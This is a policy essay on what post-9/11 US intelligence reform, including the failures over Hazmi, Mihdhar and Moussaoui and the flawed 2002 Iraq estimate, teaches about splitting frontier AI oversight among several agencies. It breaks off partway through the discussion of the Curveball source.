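# Lessons from post-9/11 intelligence reform for multi-agency oversight of frontier AI

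## How US intelligence was organised before and after 2001

The United States intelligence community is the group of federal agencies and departmental offices that collect and analyse information about foreign powers, foreign groups and threats to national security. On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners and killed 2,977 people, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026). Congress investigated first, and the Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002) found that the agencies had information that was clearly relevant to the attacks, particularly when considered together, but none that gave their time, place or specific nature. By the end of 2004, Congress and President George W. Bush had put a new director over the agencies and created new offices to pool their information.

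Beyond terrorism, that reform bears on whether several bodies that share the job of catching a failure catch more between them or each leave the work to the others. People who design oversight of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) ask this because the United States has also divided that oversight among several agencies. AI oversight is too new to have much of a record, but intelligence reform has had more than twenty years of inquiries, audits and failures. The two are also directly linked, because in October 2026 the White House announced a new group on AI led by the Director of National Intelligence, an office the reform created.

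### The agencies and their director

The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Intelligence Gamble* (2005) listed 15 members of the US intelligence community, one of them a unit of the Department of Homeland Security, which did not exist in 2001. Five members do only intelligence work. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits spies abroad and analyses information from all sources. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. Of the other three, one runs spy satellites, one interprets images and maps, and one serves the armed forces. The remaining ten members are parts of departments that mainly do other work. They include offices in the Treasury and the State Department, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in the Justice Department.

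In 2001 the Director of Central Intelligence was the nominal head of the US intelligence community. *How to Do It?*, a chapter in the bipartisan 9/11 Commission's July 2004 report on the attacks, says the director had to run the CIA, manage the whole community, and serve as the president's chief intelligence adviser. The commissioners found that no recent director had done all three well, and that management of the community usually suffered.

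The director also had little formal power over the agencies. Those inside the Defense Department accounted for about 80 percent of intelligence spending, according to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. The director could combine the agencies' budget requests into one submission, but could not move money between agencies or dismiss the heads of the big defence agencies. In practice, a director's authority depended on how close he was to the president.

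US intelligence was also divided between foreign and domestic work. The National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, denied it police powers and any internal security role, partly because of FBI lobbying and partly because of fears of creating an American Gestapo. The FBI kept the domestic work, which included both solving crimes and watching for spies and terrorists. Its managers measured performance largely by arrests and convictions, so agents did little for their careers by working on long intelligence cases that might never produce either. In 2000, the FBI still had twice as many agents working on drug enforcement as on counterterrorism.

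### The wall

Inside the Justice Department, another barrier, which officials called "the wall", separated people working on intelligence cases from people working on criminal ones. It began as a safeguard against abuses by the FBI, which had run a covert programme against domestic organisations and dissidents from 1956 to 1971 and had also used unlawful wiretaps. After congressional investigators exposed these practices, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which required the government to get approval from a special court before wiretapping a suspected foreign agent inside the United States.

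The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) describes the different legal tests for the two kinds of case. For a criminal search, agents had to show a magistrate probable cause to believe they would find evidence of a crime. For a FISA order, they had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and a senior official had to certify that "the purpose" was to collect foreign intelligence. Agents who lacked the evidence for a criminal warrant might therefore be tempted to use FISA to gather evidence for a prosecution. Courts guarded against this by asking whether foreign intelligence had been the "primary purpose" of the surveillance. If prosecutors had taken the lead, a trial judge could throw out the evidence, and the FISA court could refuse the next application.

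The 1994 espionage case against CIA officer Aldrich Ames led the Justice Department to write rules addressing this worry. FBI agents had consulted prosecutors so often during the investigation that Richard Scruggs, who headed the department's office that presented applications to the FISA court, thought they might have broken the statute. Scruggs proposed a wall between the two sides, with his office controlling all contact between them. Attorney General Janet Reno's procedures of July 1995 were less strict. They required the FBI to notify prosecutors in the department's Criminal Division when an intelligence case turned up signs of a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could then give advice but not direct the surveillance.

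Practice soon became much stricter than the rules. According to the 9/11 Commission, Scruggs's former office took on the gatekeeper's role anyway, by threatening to stop presenting the FBI's applications to the court. The FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could end a career. Agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could not share any FISA material with criminal investigators, and later that they could not share any intelligence at all. NSA officials could not easily tell which of their reports drew on FISA surveillance, so by late 2000 they had put restrictions on all of the agency's counterterrorism reports.

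Attorney General John Ashcroft testified that the 1995 documents were behind specific failures to share information in the summer of 2001. Grewe (2004), in *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing*, a study for the Commission's staff, examined those episodes and concluded that the 1995 procedures had not controlled the decisions. For example, the procedures did not apply to the search for two of the future hijackers. They covered contacts with prosecutors and information that the FBI had collected in its own intelligence cases, but in this search FBI agents wanted information that came from other agencies. In October 2001 Congress relaxed the FISA test from "the purpose" to "a significant purpose". This eased the legal concern that had led to the wall, but it could not by itself undo habits that were already stricter than the law required.

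### The reforms in order

- 11 September 2001: al-Qaeda carries out the attacks.
- 2003: the government opens the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, which merges the agencies' reporting on terrorism. Until then the White House had in effect done that work itself, according to the National Counterterrorism Center's *NCTC Primer*.
- July 2004: the 9/11 Commission publishes its report, with 41 recommendations. They include a single director for the intelligence community and a national centre for counterterrorism.
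- 27 August 2004: Bush signs four executive orders. One, *Executive Order 13354* (2004), in the Federal Register, creates the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which takes over the work of the 2003 centre. Another, *Executive Order 13353* (2004), in the Federal Register, sets up a board to safeguard civil liberties.
- 17 December 2004: Bush signs Congress's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, IRTPA for short.

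The reorganisation went from report to statute in five months, which is quick for its size. The Air & Space Forces Association reported that eleven former senior officials, including Henry Kissinger and the former CIA director Robert Gates, warned that rushing to solutions before understanding the problems was "a recipe for failure". The Senate passed the final bill by 89 votes to 2. The act has lasted, and Congress was still amending it in December 2025.

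The reforms after 2001 created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who was to lead the intelligence community and advise the president but not run the CIA. The Director of Central Intelligence had previously done all three jobs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) supports the DNI. The reforms also created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which was to be the government's primary organisation for analysing terrorism intelligence, except where it concerned purely domestic terrorism. The NCTC could also plan operations and assign roles to other agencies, but it could not direct the operations.

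Congress defined the information sharing environment as "an approach": a set of rules and linked systems through which federal, state, local and tribal bodies, and private firms where appropriate, would exchange information about terrorism. Fusion centers are state or local offices where police and federal agencies combine local officers' observations with federal information about threats. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was to protect constitutional rights as agencies shared information, and the act required the president to consult it on privacy guidelines.

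### Noticing a danger and acting on it

Redundancy means giving the same task to more than one body, so that one can catch what another misses. If gas leaks into a stairwell shared by six households, somebody will probably smell it, even if one neighbour has a cold and another is away. But each neighbour may assume that another has already rung the gas company, in which case nobody rings. This is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each of several bodies to act less because others could act. Extra neighbours therefore make it more likely that someone notices the leak, but may make it less likely that anyone deals with it. A caretaker whose job is to make the call would be the leak's owner, meaning the named official or agency that must decide and act on a given warning.

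All three were present in the US government in 2001. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, had four layers of defence against hijacking: intelligence, checks on passengers before they reached the airport gate, screening at checkpoints, and security on board. If one layer failed, another was supposed to stop the attacker, but on 11 September all the hijackers got through. Each layer was weak, and some of them also relied on the same assumption, that an attacker would want to live. When a computer flagged a passenger as a possible risk, staff took extra care only with checked luggage, in case it held a bomb. Flight crews learned to give hijackers what they asked for and land the plane safely. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together.

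The NSA provides an example of diffusion of responsibility. It had the technical ability to report on communications with suspected terrorist facilities in the Middle East, but its officials did not ask the FISA court for warrants to collect calls between people in the United States and foreign countries. The 9/11 Commission found that they regarded this as the FBI's job and also did not want to appear to be targeting people at home.

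The commissioners often asked witnesses "Who is the quarterback?" and concluded that no one had been firmly in charge of the cases they examined. The FBI did give each investigation an owner of a kind, a single field office, and New York had all the Bin Ladin cases. Agents elsewhere were then often reluctant to spend effort on matters that they did not control and got no credit for. Naming an owner may make action more likely but problems harder to notice, if everyone else stops looking.

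In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 (IRTPA), Congress gave the main responsibility for terrorism analysis to one centre, the National Counterterrorism Center. It also called for an information network with "no single points of failure" and directed the centre to give other agencies the intelligence they needed for "independent, alternative analysis".

### Threat-finders and overseers

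Most of these bodies, including the CIA, the NSA, the NCTC and the fusion centers, look for threats from terrorists, spies and foreign governments. An overseer has a duty to watch, test, inspect or correct another body's conduct. The FISA court oversees surveillance by the FBI, inspectors general examine their own departments, congressional committees question the agencies, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews how counterterrorism affects people's rights. The DNI has both roles, leading the agencies that look for threats and checking their work. IRTPA required the director to assign someone to review whether finished intelligence reports were objective and well reasoned.

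Threat-finders and overseers can fail in different ways. Terrorists hide, so a threat-finder usually fails by missing information or not connecting it. An overseer knows which organisation it has to watch, but that organisation can argue, delay and lobby. The FAA faced both problems. It kept a 40-person intelligence unit to assess threats to aviation, and it wrote and enforced security rules for airlines, an industry that Congress had also told it to promote. A longtime FAA security official summed up the airlines' response to those rules as "decry, deny and delay". Overseers can also make threat-finders less effective, as happened with the wall, when fear of the FISA court's reaction kept agents from talking to one another.

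A government body that tests AI models does some threat-finding and some oversight. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, acts much like a threat-finder when its staff search a model for dangerous abilities that nobody has noticed yet. An agency that checks whether an AI company has kept its safety commitments is an overseer in the strict sense, and the company can respond to it. Evidence from fusion centers is mainly relevant to threat-finding, while evidence from inspectors and review boards is mainly relevant to oversight.

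## The case for putting one body in charge

After the attacks, most public discussion of the missed chances was about "watchlisting", "information sharing" and "connecting the dots". The 9/11 Commission thought these labels were too narrow because they "describe the symptoms, not the disease". In its view, the underlying problem was that nobody managed a case across the whole government. Such a manager would have drawn on intelligence from any agency, assigned tasks to each, checked progress and quickly taken obstacles to someone with the power to remove them.

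The agencies sometimes cooperated, but the commissioners wanted what they called joint action, in which people from different agencies define the problem and plan the response together. When agencies cooperate, one of them defines the problem and asks the others for help. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the same report, compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team. It lists ten missed opportunities between January 2000 and August 2001, seven of which mainly concern two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar.

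### Hazmi and Mihdhar

In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials correctly guessed that "Nawaf" and "Khalid" might belong to "an operational cadre". The NSA's database held enough information to show that Nawaf was probably Nawaf al Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid. With that surname, the State Department could have found that Hazmi had a US visa, issued in Jeddah at almost the same time as Khalid al Mihdhar's. But the NSA saw its job as answering other agencies' requests, and no agency asked it to identify the men.

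The CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in early January 2000 and learned that he had a US visa. It did not tell the FBI or put him on the State Department's watchlist, which might have alerted an embassy or a border post. When Mihdhar and his companions flew to Bangkok, the warning reached officials there too late, and on 13 January they reported that they had lost the men. The next day, the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking them, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anybody was. Hazmi and Mihdhar landed in Los Angeles on 15 January and, according to the Commission's *The Attack Looms*, moved to San Diego about two weeks later.

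In March 2000, a cable from Bangkok reported Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Several people in the CIA unit opened it, but none of them acted on it. *The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on the summer of 2001, explains that CIA desk officers, unlike FBI agents, did not follow a case from beginning to end, and that the officer who had handled the Kuala Lumpur meeting had moved on to other work.

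Another chance came from the investigation of the USS *Cole*, a US warship that al-Qaeda bombed in Yemen in October 2000. In January 2001, a source who worked with both the CIA and the FBI recognised "Khallad", who had helped direct the bombing, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. This tied Mihdhar to a senior al-Qaeda figure. Mihdhar had left the United States by then and would need a new visa to return, so a watchlist entry might have caught him. The CIA did not resume its search for him. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, later testified that the FBI had known about the identification from the beginning, but the Commission concluded from the documents that the FBI's *Cole* investigators had not.

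In May 2001 a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission called "John", reread the old cables with a CIA colleague. The cables mentioned Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. John decided that "something bad was definitely up", but he was thinking about Malaysia and did not check whether either man was in the United States. He told the Commission that the CIA played "zone defense", watching places, while the FBI played "man-to-man".

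On 11 June, analysts from both agencies met the FBI's *Cole* investigators in New York. "Jane", an FBI analyst, showed them the photographs. She had also found NSA reports about the Kuala Lumpur meeting, but these carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission, so she kept them to herself. "Dave", a CIA analyst, knew about the visa, the Los Angeles flight and Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He said later that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane said she had assumed Dave would speak up if he knew the answers. Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

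"Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, finally connected the evidence while working in her free time. John had asked her to go through the Kuala Lumpur material again. On 21 August she found the cable of March 2000, and the next day immigration officials confirmed that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Both men's names went on the watchlist on 24 August. On 28 August, Jane asked the FBI's New York office to find Mihdhar, but she marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. She also wrongly told an experienced *Cole* investigator that the wall barred him from the search. The office gave the job to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he asked Los Angeles for help on 11 September.

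The 9/11 Commission considered who was supposed to manage this case and wrote, "One answer is that everyone had the job." James Pavitt, the CIA's head of operations, said that responsibility lay with everyone involved, and especially with the field location where the suspects were at the time. By that rule, the main responsibility moved to a different field location each time the suspects flew somewhere new. Pavitt also said that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center was supposed to manage all the parts of the case, but the head of the al-Qaeda unit at the time did not think it was his job to tell others what to do.

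This is strong evidence of diffusion of responsibility, though not proof that an owner would have prevented the attacks. The Commission doubted that watchlisting alone would have prevented them, since neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. But if agents had found the two men, they could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, which the commissioners thought could have derailed the plot. A different theory is that the CIA withheld the information because it hoped to recruit the two men. Philip Zelikow, the Commission's former executive director, rejected this theory in *9/11 Commission Director* for lack of evidence.

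### Phoenix and Minneapolis

In a July 2001 memo, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters and two agents in New York that Bin Ladin might be sending students to civil aviation schools. He had noticed an "inordinate number" of people of interest to investigators attending such schools in Arizona. He recommended that headquarters compile a list of the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies, and seek authority to get visa information on applicants. Headquarters did none of this. The managers he had addressed the memo to did not see it until after the attacks, and the New York office took no action.

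The Phoenix memo is weaker evidence for the 9/11 Commission's diagnosis than the Mihdhar case, because the warning never left the FBI. Its author also worried mainly about bombs on aircraft. The Commission did not believe that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought it might have led the FBI to take its next flight-school case more seriously.

That case began on 15 August, when the FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but was paying to train on a Boeing 747 simulator. The case agent learned that Moussaoui held jihadist beliefs and could not plausibly explain $32,000 in his bank account. The agent suspected he might be planning a hijacking. Immigration officers arrested Moussaoui for overstaying his visa. To search his laptop under FISA, the agents had to connect him to a foreign power.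 The French government linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters thought this was not enough, and its lawyers declined to submit an application.

News of Moussaoui's arrest spread widely. On 23 August, Tenet received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw it as an FBI case and did not discuss it with the FBI or the White House. On 4 September the FBI sent a summary to six other agencies, including the FAA, but left out the case agent's view that Moussaoui planned to hijack an aircraft. The Minneapolis supervisor then sent the agent to the local FAA office to supply the missing details, apparently without result. The FBI's acting director did not hear of the arrest until 11 September. Two days after the attacks, British intelligence learned that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. The Commission believed this information would have broken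 the deadlock over the search had it arrived in August.

The FBI was in charge of Moussaoui's case, and a central office with the authority to decide said no. That office had no reason to connect the case with the alarming reports reaching senior officials that summer. The officials who received those warnings did not have specific cases like his. On 5 July, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, arranged for the CIA to brief several domestic agencies. Attendees later said they had understood that they could not send advisories to their field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could share but never received one. The national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, and her deputy did not feel that coordinating domestic agencies was their job.

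Making a unit responsible for one part of a job can also leave nobody responsible for another part. The CIA had given responsibility for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the organiser of the attacks, to a unit that tracked fugitives, because a US court had already indicted him. That unit did no analysis, so when reports arrived in 2001 that he was recruiting people to travel to the United States, nobody had the job of working out what the reports meant.

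### The remedy

The 9/11 Commission traced these failures to six problems in how the government had organised intelligence:

- **Barriers to joint work.** Agencies organised themselves around how they collected information, such as intercepts or images, and not around the problems they had to solve.
- **No common standards at home and abroad.** Agencies did not collect, process, share and analyse foreign and domestic information to the same standard.
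- **Divided management.** The Defense Department housed the NSA and the satellite and imagery agencies, and its growing demands left the Director of Central Intelligence with less say over them.
- **Weak power to set priorities.** The director could not easily move money and people to the most urgent work.
- **Too many jobs.** The director's three roles were too much for one person.
- **Too much complexity and secrecy.** Few outsiders could follow the rules, and the government kept even total spending secret.

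A memo from December 1998 shows how little a director's orders could achieve. Tenet wrote, "We are at war," and asked that the CIA and the wider intelligence community spare no resources or people against al-Qaeda. The head of the NSA believed the memo applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could, so they assumed it was meant for everybody else.

Zelikow (2012), in *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004*, reduced the choice to how much central authority the agencies needed and where in the government to put it. The Commission proposed a National Intelligence Director, who would receive the national intelligence budget and divide it among the agencies, move money between them, approve nominations for their heads, and set common rules for staff and information systems. National intelligence centres under the director would each cover one subject,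 such as terrorism or China, and draw on every agency's knowledge of it. Congress created the director's post as the DNI, but gave it less power over the Defense Department's agencies than the Commission wanted.

To explain how the NCTC would plan operations, the commissioners imagined that the NSA had discovered a suspected terrorist travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. Analysts at the centre would work out who the person was. The centre would then take responsibility for the case, which no one had done in the Mihdhar case. It would ask the CIA to act overseas, the Department of Homeland Security to watch the borders and the FBI to do its part, and would follow the case and change the plan as needed. An agency head who objected could take the dispute to the National Security Council and the president.

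The commissioners took their model from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganised the US armed forces. Under that system, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps train and equip their people, then assign them to a joint commander, who leads operations in a particular region. The act also required officers to serve outside their own service to be promoted, and the Commission credited it with changing the culture of the Defense Department. Under the Commission's plan, the intelligence agencies would supply people and equipment, as the services do, and the centres would plan the operations. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, reminded the Commission that each service had to "give up some of their turf".

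The comparison is weak on command, because a joint commander gives orders to the forces in a region, while the NCTC could only plan and assign. Goldwater-Nichols also had a drawback. After US missile strikes on Afghanistan in August 1998, other members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff let the press know they were unhappy that, in keeping with the act, only their chairman had been consulted. The Commission cited this as one of the serious disadvantages of keeping counterterrorism policy within a small circle.

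The commissioners also made a practical argument against overlap. By 2004, four major units in different parts of the government were analysing terrorism, and the FBI was building up its own capability. The commissioners wrote that the government had too few experienced analysts and linguists for so much duplication. This argument would be weaker if the government could train more people.

### Better practice instead of new boxes

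Several critics accepted the Commission's history but did not think its remedy followed from it. Falkenrath (2004), in his review essay *The 9/11 Commission Report*, argued that the Commission's recommendations were not based on its analysis of the events. The idea of a national intelligence director was also much older than the attacks. *US Intelligence Community Reform Studies Since 1947* (Warner and McDonald, 2005) examined 14 earlier reform efforts. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, argued in *Unintelligent Design* (The National Interest, 2010) that the watchlisting delays happened because busy officers did not make good use of existing procedures. In his experience, officers who wanted to help each other did so without first consulting an organisation chart.

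Other critics thought the Commission had neglected intelligence work itself. Schmitt, in *Truth to Power*, estimated that no more than half a dozen of the report's nearly 500 pages directly concerned the craft of analysis. A former CIA officer, writing in the Jamestown Foundation's *The 9/11 Commission Report*, said the plot went undetected mainly because the CIA had no spies in al-Qaeda. He also thought Congress could have given the new powers to the existing director, who could delegate like the head of any large company.

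The 9/11 Commission had anticipated some of this. "Good people can overcome bad structures," it wrote. "They should not have to." It opposed simply strengthening the old director, who also ran the CIA, because the CIA competes with other agencies for money and its head should not decide how that money is divided. It also saw law and custom as reasons not to give the head of the CIA a role in domestic intelligence. The Commission urged the CIA to rebuild its clandestine service, and expected that a director who only ran the CIA would have more time for that work.

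The 9/11 Commission's own history gave the critics one very good piece of evidence. In December 1999, government agencies worked together against terrorism without a new director or centre. Jordan had arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists, and a US customs agent had caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives from Canada to bomb Los Angeles airport. Information flowed freely, even from the FBI. In a message quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inside the 9/11 Commission* (2008), Zelikow attributed this mainly to the huge publicity around Ressam's arrest, which he contrasted with the "muffling secrecy" of summer 2001. This suggests that public alarm can partly substitute for a single chief, at least for a few weeks.

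High-level attention did not save the Mihdhar case. The CIA lost the trail in January 2000, when al-Qaeda was, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 2*, the government's top national security priority. Top officials were discussing the danger almost every day, but nobody was managing the search. Pillar is right that better use of the watchlist would have helped. But different people in two agencies repeatedly dropped the case over twenty months, which is hard to blame on individual carelessness.

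### Hindsight

Pillar also objected that officers had so much irrelevant information that the important signals became clear only afterwards. The commissioners warned themselves of this too, quoting Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor, who said that relevant signals are much easier to pick out after the event. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands or more.

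The Commission replied that the government had not used its own methods for dealing with this problem. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence analysts had learned to imagine how an enemy might attack, list the telltale signs, and look for them. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never did this for aircraft used as weapons. If it had, one obvious sign would have been suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets, and whoever received the reports from Phoenix and Minneapolis would have seen why they mattered.

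The objection that warning signs look clear only in hindsight is serious in the Phoenix case, where even the memo's author had a different kind of attack in mind. It is much weaker for Hazmi and Mihdhar. Commission staff noted that the intelligence on them came from some of the best sources analysts had at the time, ones with "notorious" links to al-Qaeda. Mary understood what the March 2000 cable meant as soon as she read it, three weeks before the attacks.

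### One chief, one mistake

A single chief's mistake can also affect every agency. Richard Posner, a federal judge, published a book criticising the reforms in 2005. According to a summary by its co-publisher, the Hoover Institution, he argued that the Commission and Congress had exaggerated the benefits of central control. Posner worried that a unified organisation would settle on one view and that its members would find it hard to dissent. He saw a similar fault in the Commission's "misguided quest for unanimity" (quoted in Anderson, 2005, *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*). The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons gave critics a recent example of a shared mistake.

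In the Center for American Progress' *Fixing Our “Intelligence” Problem*, Scott Lilly feared that a new layer of officials would hide disagreements that policymakers needed to see. In *Intelligence Recommendations Bear Scrutiny*, Carafano (2004) supported a national director but wanted the NCTC elsewhere. He argued that a director closely involved in fighting terrorism could not also give the president an independent view of how the fight was going. The director would again have two jobs, which was the problem the reform was supposed to solve.

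The Commission agreed that its proposal might concentrate too much power in one place, and wanted a law or executive order to set limits on that power. It also expected the president to weigh the centres' advice against different views from the departments of State, Defense, Homeland Security and Justice. That is a reasonable safeguard if those departments keep enough good analysts to form their own views. But the commissioners also wanted the NCTC to absorb "a significant portion of the analytical talent" in the CIA's and the Defense Department's counterterrorism units, which would leave fewer analysts outside the NCTC to notice its mistakes.

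## The case for overlapping overseers

Keeping analysts outside a central office is useful only if they catch some of its mistakes. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for such overlap in a 1969 paper, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Landau began with an emergency landing he had been through. The pilot told him afterwards that the rudder had malfunctioned and that other features of the aircraft had let him compensate. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and attributed its reliability to this redundancy.

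Many reformers wanted government to have one unit for each task and no overlap. Landau described their ideal organisation as one whose units fitted together exactly and were therefore "perfectly reliable". Acquisition Talk's blog post on his paper, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), shows how demanding this is. If a process has 100 necessary steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time.

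### The product rule

Landau drew his engineering from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes the solution, which is to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the majority answer. This can make the system more reliable than any of its parts.

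One overseer's alarm may be enough to catch a failure. If n overseers check for the same failure and each independently misses it with probability q, the probability that all of them miss it is qⁿ. When each misses 20 percent of failures, two overseers will both miss 4 percent, and three will all miss 0.8 percent. This is what Landau meant when he wrote that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield "geometric increases in reliability".

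The rule holds only if the overseers are independent, meaning that the next overseer is equally likely to miss a problem whether or not the first one did. Backups are often not independent. In 1996 the guidance computer on Ariane 5, a European rocket, produced a number too big for it to handle, shut down and passed control to its backup. As Downer recounts, the backup was identical, so it reached the same result and shut down a few milliseconds later. The rocket broke up with four satellites on board.

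A more general version of the rule covers such cases. Let r be the probability that overseer B misses a failure that overseer A has missed. The chance that both miss is then q × r. If they are independent, r equals q. For Ariane's software error, r was 1, so the backup did not help. When r is between q and 1, B helps, but less than an independent overseer would. If q is 20 percent and r is 60 percent, both miss 12 percent of failures, which is three times the 4 percent expected under independence but still less than the 20 percent that A alone would miss.

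Jonathan Bendor, who studied public transport agencies in US cities for his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*, defended Landau by arguing that parallel agencies do not have to be fully independent to be worth having, as long as one sometimes catches what the other misses. In practice, their value depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

More overseers also produce more false alarms. *Redundancy* (Bednar, 2012), a chapter on how federations protect themselves, notes that an imperfect safeguard may react too often as well as too rarely. If three independent overseers each raise a false alarm in 5 percent of safe cases, about 14 percent of safe cases will trigger at least one alarm. Requiring two of the three to agree before acting, as von Neumann's machines did, cuts that to under 1 percent. But if each overseer misses 20 percent of real failures, requiring two alarms means missing about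 10 percent of failures, compared with 0.8 percent when one alarm is enough.

### Overlap among the agencies and in Congress

In *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006), the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell examined the structure of both the intelligence agencies and their overseers in Congress. In a 2009 chapter based on that article, O'Connell describes the agencies as moving from a decentralised, redundant system to a more unified one. Congress did not unify its own oversight in the same way. The Appropriations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees all kept significant power over intelligence, and neither chamber had a primary oversight committee.

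O'Connell draws on Landau and Bendor for the benefits of redundancy, but notes that it may encourage free-riding, in which each body relies on the others' efforts. She also notes that members of Congress sit on several committees and struggle to give any one of them enough time. She does not assume that unification is an improvement, and thinks it unclear how much more effective the changes would make the agencies.

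### The Iraq estimate of 2002

In October 2002 the agencies gave policymakers a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. These estimates set out the agencies' joint judgement and record disagreements. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. After the 2003 invasion, a US-led search found no sign that Iraq had tried to restart the programme after 1991. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reconstructed the mistake in its *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report.

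The nuclear judgement depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength alloy tubes. The CIA believed they were for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that can enrich uranium for a bomb. The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for Iraq's 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research agreed with the Energy Department.

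The Energy Department had the better evidence. Its Oak Ridge laboratory found that Iraq could enrich uranium with such tubes, but inefficiently. Making one weapon a year would have taken 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges, and the department thought a country was highly unlikely to choose a method that needed so many. The tubes were also made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996.

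Both dissents survived because the people who held them worked outside the CIA. Energy Department analysts had their own laboratories and could circulate their own reports, and in August 2001 they published detailed assessments of the rocket tubes. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq was thought to have copied, but the agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. If only one office had been working on the question, that refusal might have ended the inquiry.

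The estimate recorded both departments' objections. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The committee also sided with the State Department on the larger question of whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its conclusions, reproduced in OnTheIssues' *the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq* (2004), include the department's view that the intelligence did not "add up to a compelling case" that it was.

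### Why the estimate was still wrong

The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA and the agency that interprets imagery all backed the centrifuge theory against the two dissenting departments. Their four-to-two majority was weak evidence because they had not judged independently. The CIA had drawn confidence from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's recognised experts on conventional weapons, who wrongly said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The WMD Commission found that the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. The analysts said they had never received the Energy Department's report.

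The agencies also shared an assumption that Iraq would hide its nuclear work. After the Gulf War of 1991, they had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than any of them had thought, and they did not want to be fooled again. CIA and Army analysts therefore treated Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. This reasoning turned evidence against a nuclear programme into evidence that Iraq was hiding one. The error was a common-mode failure, because the same past mistake had made analysts in several agencies too ready to believe the worst.

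Even the Energy Department accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, based on other evidence that included attempts to buy magnets and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The Commission thought this evidence far too thin. Only the State Department dissented from the overall nuclear judgement, and it still allowed for "at most, a limited" effort. Overlap had therefore produced two correct answers about the tubes but only one dissent on whether Iraq was rebuilding its programme, the question that mattered most to policymakers.

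To assess Iraq's biological weapons, the agencies relied almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him. A foreign intelligence service controlled access to him and would not let the Americans question him directly. Because all these reports came from one witness, having more agencies read them could add little unless those agencies also checked the source.

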